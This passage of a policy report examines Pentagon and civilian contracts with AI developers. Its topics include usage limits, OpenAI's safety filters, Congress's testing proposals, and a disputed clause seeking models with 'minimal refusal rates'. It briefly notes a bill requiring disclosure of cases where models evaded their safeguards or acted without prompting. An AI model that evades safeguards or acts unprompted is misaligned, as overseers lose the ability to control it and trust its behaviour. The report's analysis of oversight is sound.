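OpenAI announced its own classified agreement within hours of the break. The company argues that safeguards the developer operates protect people better than contractual prohibitions, and Anthropic's experience supports part of that argument. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the deadline that Anthropic had put its two limits both in its contracts and in Claude. Lin found, however, that the limits were purely contractual on Pentagon systems. If an analyst had used Claude to profile a whole city, Anthropic would probably never have known. A filter that OpenAI runs could at least block some of those requests.

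In a memorandum to his staff, which The Information published and the government later put before Lin, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". That is too harsh if the filters work as OpenAI describes, but they have a serious weakness. A filter processes the words of a request and often can't determine its purpose. "List this man's known associates" looks the same in a lawful investigation as in a program that collects this information on everyone. A request to identify a truck in a photograph doesn't show whether an officer will check the answer before someone fires. A contract can prohibit the purpose itself, but it depends on the customer to obey. A developer that wanted to enforce either of Anthropic's limits would need both a filter and a contract.

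OpenAI's method also gives a supplier more power during an operation, because a filter, unlike a contract clause, can interrupt a mission. NSPM-11 bans vendors from being able to block a system, which is hard to reconcile with a developer running live filters on military work.

### The objection to a private veto

Hegseth mainly accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military decisions. Anthropic's defenders answer that refusing to sell is not a veto, because the government can still act by using another supplier. An analysis in Lawfare points out that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". The Pentagon did go elsewhere within months.

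This answer depends on the government being able to buy from another developer. In February the Pentagon wanted up to six more months of Claude, and Hegseth was threatening to compel the company to supply it, so replacing the model can't have been easy. It would be harder still if developers acted together. More than 100 Google workers asked their company that month for limits like Anthropic's, according to Fortune, and employees of OpenAI and Google later filed a brief on Anthropic's side. If every leading developer adopted the same two limits, the companies would in effect be making rules for the military that no legislature had passed. Invoking the Defense Production Act would be a more honest response to that problem than finding that the supplier is a saboteur, because the government would be openly using a power that Congress gave it to obtain things it needs.

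A limit that both sides know about before they sign is a condition of sale, and the buyer can plan around it. But if officers have to ask a company's permission in the middle of a battle, the company has become part of the chain of command. In a declaration to the court, Michael repeated his disputed claim that Anthropic had proposed such an arrangement. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's willingness to discuss exceptions may have hurt it here, since a flat ban would have given Michael less to object to.

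The charge is much more persuasive against the surveillance limit. A company that says its product isn't ready for a job is exercising ordinary engineering caution, but one that says a lawful use of its product is incompatible with democratic values is making a political judgment it wasn't elected to make. Anthropic can fairly reply that it binds only itself, and that any company may decline work it thinks is wrong. That justifies giving up the contract, but it doesn't give the company's view of privacy any authority over a government that can buy a similar model from someone else.

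### Whether a supplier will enforce its limits

Other critics have the opposite worry, that a company dependent on government money will give in. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions within a few months of the Pentagon's demand. Checking whether the military was following the remaining two was also risky. The company is known to have asked how the military had used Claude only once, when its executive questioned Palantir about the Maduro operation. Michael cited that question in his memorandum as a reason for the designation. Other suppliers have surely noticed, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar punishment.

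Still, Anthropic kept the two limits when the government threatened its business. That is better evidence than a promise, but it is a single case. A smaller company with mostly government customers might not have survived the same choice, and if Hegseth was right, no other vendor had raised the concerns. OpenAI will face its own test if one of its filters blocks something a commander considers urgent.

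Staff can push back, as the Google letter shows, but much of this work is secret, and they can't object to changes they never hear about. Anthropic could make its weapons limit more credible by publishing the error rates behind it and the error rate at which it would lift the ban. Outsiders could then tell whether a later policy change came from a better model or from customer pressure.

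## The view that Congress or an independent tester should set the terms

A third group, mostly Democrats in Congress and civil liberties organizations, thinks nobody should have to take the word of either the developer or the government. They want Congress to write the limits into law, someone other than the buyer and seller to check the models, or both. Amodei gave no error rates to support his limit on autonomous weapons. According to Warren, the Pentagon has given Congress and the public no meaningful details of how it tests the models it uses.

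### The case against self-assessment

A developer earns money when an agency approves its model, and Pentagon leaders have told their staff to move fast, so both sides have a reason to accept a weak test. The people a failure would hurt usually can't read the contract and might never learn that the two sides had dropped a protective clause.

Toh and Ayoub (2026) write in *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, that Congress often can't even find out which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. Companies treat many of these systems as proprietary, so Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data to check them. They also describe technology executives gaining influence over how the military tests and oversees the products their companies sell.

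One of their examples is an AI headset for soldiers. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion, got no effective prototype, and later gave the work to Anduril. The Army did notice the problem, so buyers can catch some failures, but a headset that doesn't work is easier to spot than a model that is wrong once in 50 times.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, has more faith in the military. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by early September. Horowitz told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the revision didn't worry him much because he trusts the military to put reliability first. That is a fair point about weapons, since a drone that picks the wrong target may kill the troops who launched it. It applies less to surveillance, where a mistake mostly harms people outside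 the agency.

An independent tester can measure how often Claude mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. Congress would decide the political questions, such as how many of these mistakes are acceptable and whether the Pentagon may build profiles of Americans from data it buys.

Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to take up the political part. Nguyen broadly approves of NSPM-11 but writes that it leaves open who may set the limits on lawful use: the developer, the executive, the courts or Congress. He wants lawmakers to enact the memorandum's main safeguards, including its ban on unlawful surveillance, and to fund independent evaluation. Enacting that ban word for word would still leave open what agencies may do with the data they buy.

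The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, is harsher. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), Trump replaced a Biden-era policy whose framework banned some uses and set minimum precautions for others, without offering such a framework of his own. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", when the law also protects noncitizens in the country.

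### Letters to the Pentagon

Warren wrote to Hegseth on March 23, 2026, and again on July 6. In July she asked for the full wording of the agreements with the eight companies on classified networks, and whether the Pentagon gave any of them terms it did not offer Anthropic. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of rival models for a particular job, and how it checks targeting information that AI produces. She complained that the Pentagon's only evidence of success was that 1.3 million of its staff had used AI and entered tens of millions of prompts. Those figures show that people find the models convenient, but they don't measure how often the models are wrong.

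Warren asked for answers by July 20, unclassified as far as possible. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any answers about the contract wording or its internal testing, though it may have replied privately. By her account, it had not answered her March questions.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth what was going into the new version of Directive 3000.09 and about a week later had received no answer, according to NOTUS. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This is the Pentagon's usual position, and it leaves open how anyone checks the software before the operator gets it.

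Later letters concerned particular failures. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter from Democratic lawmakers who feared that the rush to adopt AI had led to faulty operations. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House in October for a closed-door briefing on AI contracts and past incidents. The two representatives cited a US strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and a near miss in which US forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified.

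Raskin and Garcia presented both as examples of AI misuse, but their only claim about the school was that Americans have a right to know if a chatbot's bad advice led to the strike. NOTUS reported that the cause may have been old data that labeled the school a military site. Both explanations could be true if a model relied on the old data. An investigator from outside the chain of command could find out what happened.

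As ranking members, the senior minority-party members of their committees, Raskin and Garcia normally can't issue subpoenas on their own. The White House and the Pentagon can ignore such letters with little consequence.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has more power through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense policy law it passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, has nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 act, but only a committee had approved the Senate version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

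| Measure | Status | Whom it binds | What it requires before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 act, section 1533 | Law | Pentagon | Guidelines for evaluating models it may buy and a process for approving uses, with no minimum performance |
| 2026 act, section 1513 | Law | Pentagon and, through its contract rules, firms that develop, deploy, store or host AI | Security measures against insider threats, corrupted training data and tampering |
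| 2026 act, section 1535 | Law | Pentagon | Nothing directly; a committee must report on policy for more advanced AI by January 31, 2027 |
| 2026 act, section 1061 | Law | Pentagon | Nothing; it must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving its rules on an autonomous weapon |
| 2027 act, Senate version | Committee approved it in June 2026 | Pentagon | Realistic testing, human supervision and a way to stop the system |
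| 2027 act, House version | House has passed it | Pentagon | In the committee draft, a new autonomy policy within a year, with procedures to identify the responsible commanders |
| Gillibrand's military AI bill | Introduced June 2, 2026 | Pentagon | Special treatment of "high-consequence" uses; no AI in nuclear targeting |
| Schiff's HALO Act | Introduced in 2026 | Pentagon | Safety requirements and accountable individuals for AI-assisted weapon systems |
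| Kelly and Subramanyam's bill | Introduced in 2026; Senate version of the 2027 act includes much of it | Pentagon | Systems that leave commanders ultimately responsible for force |
| Banks and Gillibrand's bill | Proposed in the Senate by October 2026 | Contractors with AI deals of $100 million or more | No test; disclosure of security practices and known problems |

None of the four enacted provisions requires the Pentagon to get an outsider's approval before it uses a model. Section 1533 comes closest to a general testing duty. By June 2027, a team under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework for assessing models, and by January 2028 it must assess the department's major AI systems. The Pentagon would still be assessing its own purchases. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year. GenAI.mil and Maven easily exceed that threshold,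 but a small unit's use of the newest model to plan raids might not meet it.

The Senate's 2027 version has more detail. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traces most of its language on autonomous weapons and military AI to a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how a system selected its targets and a central file of failures and near misses. AI would not be allowed to make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also wants the military to "maximize uses" of AI. It kept the directive's vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it added features such as manual control. The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon.

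Descriptions of the Senate's surveillance clause differ. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. NOTUS describes a narrower ban on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals", and Liang calls the protections less specific than those in other Democratic bills. The broader ban would write into law much of the limit over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, while the narrower one might still allow bulk analysis of purchased data.

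Some of the separate bills would also cover AI that only advises. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) applies to weapon systems in which AI recommends or attacks targets, so it might cover a language model that suggests targets if the model counts as part of a weapon system. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists intelligence support for lethal targeting, cyber operations and domestic surveillance among its high-consequence uses. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, apparently of the same bill, it would require designated officials with the practical ability to override the system.

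Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that a joint bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without prompting. Contractors would have 72 hours to report a security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying behavior once they knew it was material. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

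This is much of what Amodei says a developer knows and its customers don't. The bill would give it to the Pentagon, but not to an independent tester or the public. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's version of the 2027 act, has a section with a very similar title, so the idea could become law even if the separate bill fails.

### Who would do the testing

Congress has a poor record of paying for the work it orders. It told the section 1535 committee to meet at least quarterly but gave it no staff or budget of its own. The Pentagon had until April 1 to set up the committee, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by the end of June. The Senate bill would give the realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds, according to Liang. Outside the Pentagon, CAISI tests models only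 under voluntary agreements.

Supporters can answer that a shortage of experts is a reason to hire more. Congress decides the budget, and Nguyen has asked it to fund both staff and computing power. The shortage also weakens the case for leaving the job to the Pentagon. A tester would need fewer people if it started from a developer's list of known faults, like the one Banks and Gillibrand want. But without the money, a new testing duty could do harm by making an unchecked model look approved.

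### Laws that take longer than models

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be outdated within six months. The timetable in section 1533 supports his view. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release, but the first assessments the section requires are due two years after the law passed. By then the Pentagon may have replaced the models it was using when Congress voted.

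Congress can avoid part of this problem by legislating duties and leaving the technical details to others. It could require a test before use and a named official who answers for the result, and let experts revise the test as models change. Such rules can last. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and Horowitz, whose job was to update it in 2022, says the current version was meant to adapt to new technology. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that more detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them.

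Testing would still take time, but the Pentagon already accepts some delay. ChatGPT spent months in security testing before it reached GenAI.mil. Some weapons are needed sooner, and the directive allows waivers for "urgent military need". Section 1061 is a sensible check on these waivers because it requires the Pentagon to explain each one to Congress. It leaves a gap, though, because the Pentagon must say how long it expects a waiver to last but doesn't have to report extending it.

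### Checking classified uses

Many of the most dangerous uses are secret. A tester who can't see the task can't judge whether a model is fit for it, and an enemy could learn from published results which mistakes to provoke.

Congress already has ways to oversee secret work. Its committees hold closed briefings like the one Raskin and Garcia requested. Section 1061 requires an unclassified notice that names the weapon and gives the reason for the waiver, and it allows a classified annex. The Pentagon could likewise publish the limits on use in its AI contracts and keep the missions secret. Independent testers could get security clearances. OpenAI says its own cleared engineers will work alongside the government, so a few cleared testers would add little risk.

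Closed briefings are a limited check because the department chooses much of what members of Congress see, and members can't repeat it to voters or to outside experts who might spot a mistake. Given the distrust of this White House that Horowitz describes, members would need testers who examine the models themselves and report directly to Congress.

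## What the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies say

Congress has set few binding limits on how the Pentagon uses frontier models, so contracts set many of the rules that laws might otherwise set. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits matters such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

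The public has seen only parts of these contracts. The largest release came in September 2026, when Biddle reported on more than 400 pages that The Intercept had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit, posts the documents online. They cover the 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and later amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Only one document, from OpenAI's file, deals with use on classified networks. OpenAI had already published some clauses of that agreement.

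### A contract form with few default terms

The four companies signed other transaction agreements, which are common for defense prototypes. A standard federal contract includes many clauses from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. These clauses let the government inspect and reject what it buys, and they set out how to end the contract and settle disputes. The usual terms for commercial products also include a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, though they normally excuse the seller from paying for losses that follow from a defect.

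An other transaction agreement falls outside that rulebook, so most of these terms apply only if the parties write them in. Biddle doesn't describe a warranty, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses, or a deadline for reporting a failure in any of the four agreements, and OpenAI quotes none in the clauses it published. The agreements may still contain such terms, since much of the text is redacted and neither account covers every clause.

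This form of agreement is sensible for prototypes, because it lets the Pentagon work with companies that would otherwise stay away because of the paperwork, and a prototype may never leave the laboratory. But these prototypes became the basis of tools now used across the Pentagon's classified networks, where a missing warranty matters more.

These agreements are also harder for outsiders to find. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* explains that they don't have to appear on USASpending.gov, the government's public spending site. HigherGov, a commercial database, does have an entry for OpenAI's agreement, titled *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*. It shows that the agreement began in June 2025, that its end date has been extended by a year to June 2027, and that its potential value is $1,999,999, one dollar more than at signing. The Pentagon had announced a ceiling of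 $200 million. Officials last changed the entry on March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI's classified deal, but it doesn't mention classified networks.

### Terms all four companies accepted in 2025

The 2025 agreements resemble research partnerships more than software purchases. An "information sharing" provision in all four lets the Pentagon brief the companies on its missions and threats and share its plans for AI and its benchmark data (sets of test problems drawn from military uses). In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and advise it on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies are to join tabletop exercises, in which participants work through a simulated crisis.

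The benchmark data may matter most for safety, because a developer that can't see classified work has few other ways to learn how its model handles intercepted messages or drone video. The provision permits the Pentagon to share this data but doesn't require it to. If a company trains its model on the benchmark problems, a high score may show only that the model has learned the test, so the Pentagon would have to hold some problems back to get a fair result.

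The companies must also provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers that AI might pose. The stated aim is to prepare the Pentagon for risks from "subsequent near-term frontier AI models or features". That helps with planning, but an officer won't learn from a forecast about next year's model that this year's model confuses similar names. A candid company could use the briefings on model performance to disclose known faults, but the terms that Biddle reports don't specify which faults it must disclose or how soon. The bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand would add deadlines for disclosure.

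Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to relying on developers for this work at all. She told Biddle that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She sees a conflict of interest and wants independent assessment instead. She is right that a seller shouldn't be the only judge of its product. But the Pentagon would lose useful information by dropping the briefings, because outside testers also need to know where the developer has already seen the model fail.

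The companies don't seem to learn about particular operations through these exchanges. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether US forces had used Claude in the strike on the Iranian school, he said he did not know.

The contracts also include plans for "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge University researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that this casts doubt on the companies' later promises about autonomous weapons. This language is weak evidence for that, because an autonomous system may be a supply drone or a program that patches computers, and Anthropic never objected to partly autonomous weapons. But it shows that all four companies had agreed to help adapt their models to military work, which makes it harder for any of them to describe itself as merely the supplier of a general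 product.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

As the work went on, the Pentagon added more deliverables, the items a company must supply. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, but one in OpenAI's file remained readable. Modification P00003 includes "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" for unspecified "national security problem sets". It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

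OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the final contract contained this wording. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that it came from an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. He said the company had never agreed to such contract language.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the version with the disputed wording was the signed one. Biddle had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the released documents carries a draft marking. A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

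Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have released the correct version since.

OpenAI's account is plausible, because an agency can easily send out the wrong draft. It also goes further than the Pentagon's. Department spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That could be true even if the phrase had been in P00003, because the two sides signed a newer version on February 27. The newer version has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted all the text below it. Either side could probably settle whether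 the phrase was in P00003 by publishing the signed version.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. After the February deal, however, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, wrote on LinkedIn that the department "was not asking us to modify how our models behave" (quoted in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). The two statements seem to conflict, though she may have meant only the final talks.

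OpenAI also says it is not supplying models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. A model could fit that description and still refuse very little, because developers can train it to accept targeting work but still refuse, for example, to help with a biological weapon. In September 2026, Vincent reported on the first wide deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. If the Pentagon specifies how rarely such a model refuses, it shares responsibility when the model complies with a request it should have refused.

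The Mission Models item is also the only deliverable in the released text that Biddle describes as covering tests of a model. The readable part doesn't include a pass mark or show who would decide that a model had failed. Khlaaf had worried about testing from the start, saying in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the timescales she saw for the four awards.

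### OpenAI's published clauses

OpenAI reached its classified agreement on February 27, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the wording the next day and said it had three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. After a public backlash, it added wording on March 2. Altman admitted the first announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

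The Federation of American Scientists argues in *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* that red lines matter only if enforceable contract terms and technical safeguards support them. OpenAI's red lines are broader than most of the clauses it published.

| Clause | Added | Does it go beyond existing law and policy? |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, consistent with law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | February | Perhaps, but the published text doesn't define the protocols |
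| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | February | No |
| It will not take over other high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same rules | February | No |
| AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09 | February | Only if the Pentagon later weakens the directive |
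| Intelligence work with private information must follow the Constitution, surveillance laws, an executive order and Pentagon directives | February | No |
| No "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | February | Barely, if at all |
| No domestic law enforcement, except as the law permits | February | No |
| No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals, "consistent with applicable laws" | March | Probably |
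| No deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of them, including with purchased personal data | March | Yes |

The clause on weapons applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that judgment is a weaker standard than control. If an officer could satisfy the directive by approving in advance a system that then chooses its own targets, that would probably satisfy the clause too.

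In September, Evans told Biddle that the signed agreement reflected OpenAI's restrictions, including "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause is narrower. OpenAI relies partly on supplying its models only through the cloud, which it says rules out fully autonomous weapons, but that limits where the models run.

The clause on high-stakes decisions has a similar gap, because it covers only decisions that already require human approval. OpenAI gives "social credit", a system that scores citizens and rewards or punishes them, as an example of what it won't support. But the clause would not apply to such a system if no law or policy required a person to approve each score. The March wording might still stop the Pentagon from collecting the data.

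The February wording on surveillance was weak. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words such as "unconstrained" were "not a complete prohibition" and left leaders with options. A surveillance program with a written purpose and a supervisor is constrained, no matter how many people it covers. In a post on the dispute, thezvi argued that OpenAI's legal language offered almost no protection. Mike Masnick, founder of the blog Techdirt, said the NSA uses Executive Order 12333, one of the rules listed in the clause, to tap lines outside the United States that also carry Americans' messages.

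The original wording also covered only "private information", which didn't prevent the use of data from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI fixed much of this in March. The Pentagon now "understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The contract now forbids something the law mostly allows, as Astral Codex Ten noted. It also records the Pentagon's reading of the clause, which would make it harder for a later official to claim that purchased data doesn't count.

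The March wording also has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow a program that targets foreigners but incidentally collects data on Americans. In surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a student on a visa might have no protection. The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI presumably reads those words as a reason for the ban, but a Pentagon lawyer might read them as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The sentence on purchased data makes that second reading difficult but not impossible.

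OpenAI also says military intelligence agencies such as the NSA will not use its services under this agreement. No law requires that exclusion. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" it but quotes no contract clause. OpenAI says it would need a new agreement to serve those agencies, while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", which suggests a smaller change.

### What a repeated law is worth

A contract clause that repeats the law can still be useful. If the Pentagon breaks a surveillance law by using OpenAI's model, it also breaks its contract, which gives OpenAI a reason to act that it would not otherwise have. OpenAI says it could then terminate the agreement, "as with any contract".

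Under a standard federal contract, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute. An other transaction agreement lets the two sides negotiate terms that make it easier for the supplier to leave. OpenAI may well have such terms, but it hasn't published the clause.

OpenAI would also have to find out about the breach, agree with its lawyers that it was one, and be willing to lose the customer. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, wrote that "every bad intelligence scandal in the last 30 years had a legal memo". If the Pentagon has a legal opinion that its program is lawful, OpenAI might find it hard to show that the program breaches a clause that only requires the Pentagon to follow the law.

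Mulligan replied that critics were wrong to treat one clause as the only protection, because the contract also gives OpenAI control over its models and safety stack. That term would matter because a company that controls the safeguards can fairly be asked about their failures. But OpenAI has described this control without quoting the wording that grants it.

### Whether the contract freezes today's rules

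OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the government would still have to meet the old standards when it used OpenAI's models, even if it loosened the rules. Mulligan made the same argument. The published text supports this argument for one rule.

That rule is Directive 3000.09, which the testing clause cites with its date, January 25, 2023. If the revision ordered by NSPM-11 requires less testing, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 standard still applies to its models. But the clause on human control has no date and depends on what "Department policy requires", which most naturally means the policy in force when someone uses the system. If the Pentagon stopped requiring a human decision in missile defense, OpenAI's limit would probably narrow too.

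The surveillance clauses help OpenAI even less. They cite the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years identify the laws, which Congress has amended many times. Nobody would expect the Pentagon to follow the 1978 text. The clauses cite Executive Order 12333 without a date, and a president can change that order without Congress. They also refer to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which most readers would take to mean the current ones.

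In OpenAI's favor, courts often read a contract in light of the law at the time of signing, and an unpublished clause may expressly fix the rules that depend on existing law as they stood then. The March ban on using purchased data doesn't depend on a law that could be repealed, so it protects better against future changes than the clauses OpenAI cites for that purpose.

Even a successful freeze would preserve the old rules with their exceptions, including the directive's waivers, and it would last only until both parties agreed to change the contract. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post on the blog thezvi, points out that OpenAI and the Pentagon had already modified their deal in the company's favor and might modify it again. The March amendment, which took three days, improved the contract, but a later one could weaken it just as quickly, and the public might learn of the change only through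 another lawsuit.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Much less is known about the other companies' terms for classified work. Bloomberg Government reported that xAI had agreed to put Grok on classified systems before OpenAI announced its deal. The wording of xAI's and Google's terms for classified use is not public, and The Intercept was still waiting for those documents in September.

The one difference Biddle found in the records is that OpenAI's February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", while no released document from Google or xAI does. This could mean that only OpenAI negotiated an oversight role for itself. But this compares OpenAI's classified agreement with mostly earlier paperwork from the others, so a similar section might turn up later.

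The eight agreements of May 2026 are just as unclear. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an AI-first fighting force* says the other seven "presumably" accepted the same usage terms. That guess is doubtful for some of them. NVIDIA mainly makes chips, and Oracle and AWS mainly run computers for other people's models, so a clause about OpenAI's safety stack would make little sense in their contracts. According to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald, one company said its agreement required human oversight "in certain situations", which may mean only the situations that Pentagon policy already covers.

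In July Warren complained that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". If the companies have different terms, a commander might have to follow one set of limits with ChatGPT and another with Gemini, perhaps inside the same software. Publishing the clauses on use would show whether the companies have the identical terms that Emil Michael wanted, and could be done without revealing any mission.

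### Who answers for an error

None of the contract wording that Biddle or OpenAI has published specifies who is responsible when a model makes a mistake. The clauses deal almost entirely with what the Pentagon may use a model for. Only the testing clause addresses whether the model works, and it covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It doesn't specify who must run the tests, though the directive gives that job to the Pentagon.

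If the intelligence summary that named the wrong man came from OpenAI's model, and the man is a foreigner abroad, everyone could have kept to the published terms even though he is in custody. The surveillance clauses don't protect him. An officer approved the arrest, so the model didn't take over a decision that needed human approval. A program that summarizes reports is not an autonomous weapon, so the testing clause probably doesn't apply.

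The redacted text may contain a better answer, since the government withheld all of "System Oversight", the likeliest place for a clause on who watches the model and what happens after a failure. The February amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or mission. An engineer who helped a command set up the summarizing tool might know its weaknesses better than the officer. The published text doesn't show whether that engineer would have to warn anyone, or whose orders the engineer would follow.

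Even an unredacted copy of Anthropic's 2025 agreement might not settle the matter for Claude, because it was up to Palantir to make any promise that the finished tool would work. The release Biddle describes does not include Palantir's contracts.

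## What civilian purchasing rules require of AI suppliers

Civilian agencies mostly buy AI under standard contracts and published rules, so outsiders can see more of the terms than in the Pentagon's negotiated agreements. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issues memoranda telling agencies how to use and buy AI, but a supplier is bound only by the requirements in the contract it signs. The General Services Administration (GSA) has spent most of 2026 writing a contract clause to impose such requirements.

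### What the White House requires of agencies

OMB issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Neither covers national security systems, which are the computer systems used for military, intelligence and related work.

M-25-21 sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. A model that largely determines who gets a disability payment would count, but one that drafts press releases wouldn't. Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in conditions close to real use and write an impact assessment, which sets out what the system is for and whom it might harm. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, make sure a person can step in, and give people a way to appeal. It must also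 ask users and the public for feedback. Agencies had a year to adopt these minimum practices, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them for a particular use.

All these duties fall on the agency, while the supplier mainly has to provide information. Even an agency with no access to the inside of a supplier's model has to test it, for instance by sending it questions and checking the answers.

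M-25-22 is also addressed to agencies, but it affects suppliers because agencies must write certain terms into their contracts. One term bars a supplier from training its commercial models on an agency's non-public data without consent. Others let the agency monitor a system's performance after buying it. The law firm Bradley (2026) reads the memorandum as directing every agency to adopt requirements similar to GSA's.

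The third set of rules began with an executive order of July 2025, in which President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. OMB's guidance of December 2025, M-26-04, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. It also requires them to obtain documents from suppliers, such as the usage policy and a system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing and limits). The agency has the duty to request these documents, and the supplier has to provide them once the request is in its contract, though Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes these requirements as obligations on contractors.

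### GSA's first draft

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001 on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have brought the Pentagon's main demand into civilian purchasing. It would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

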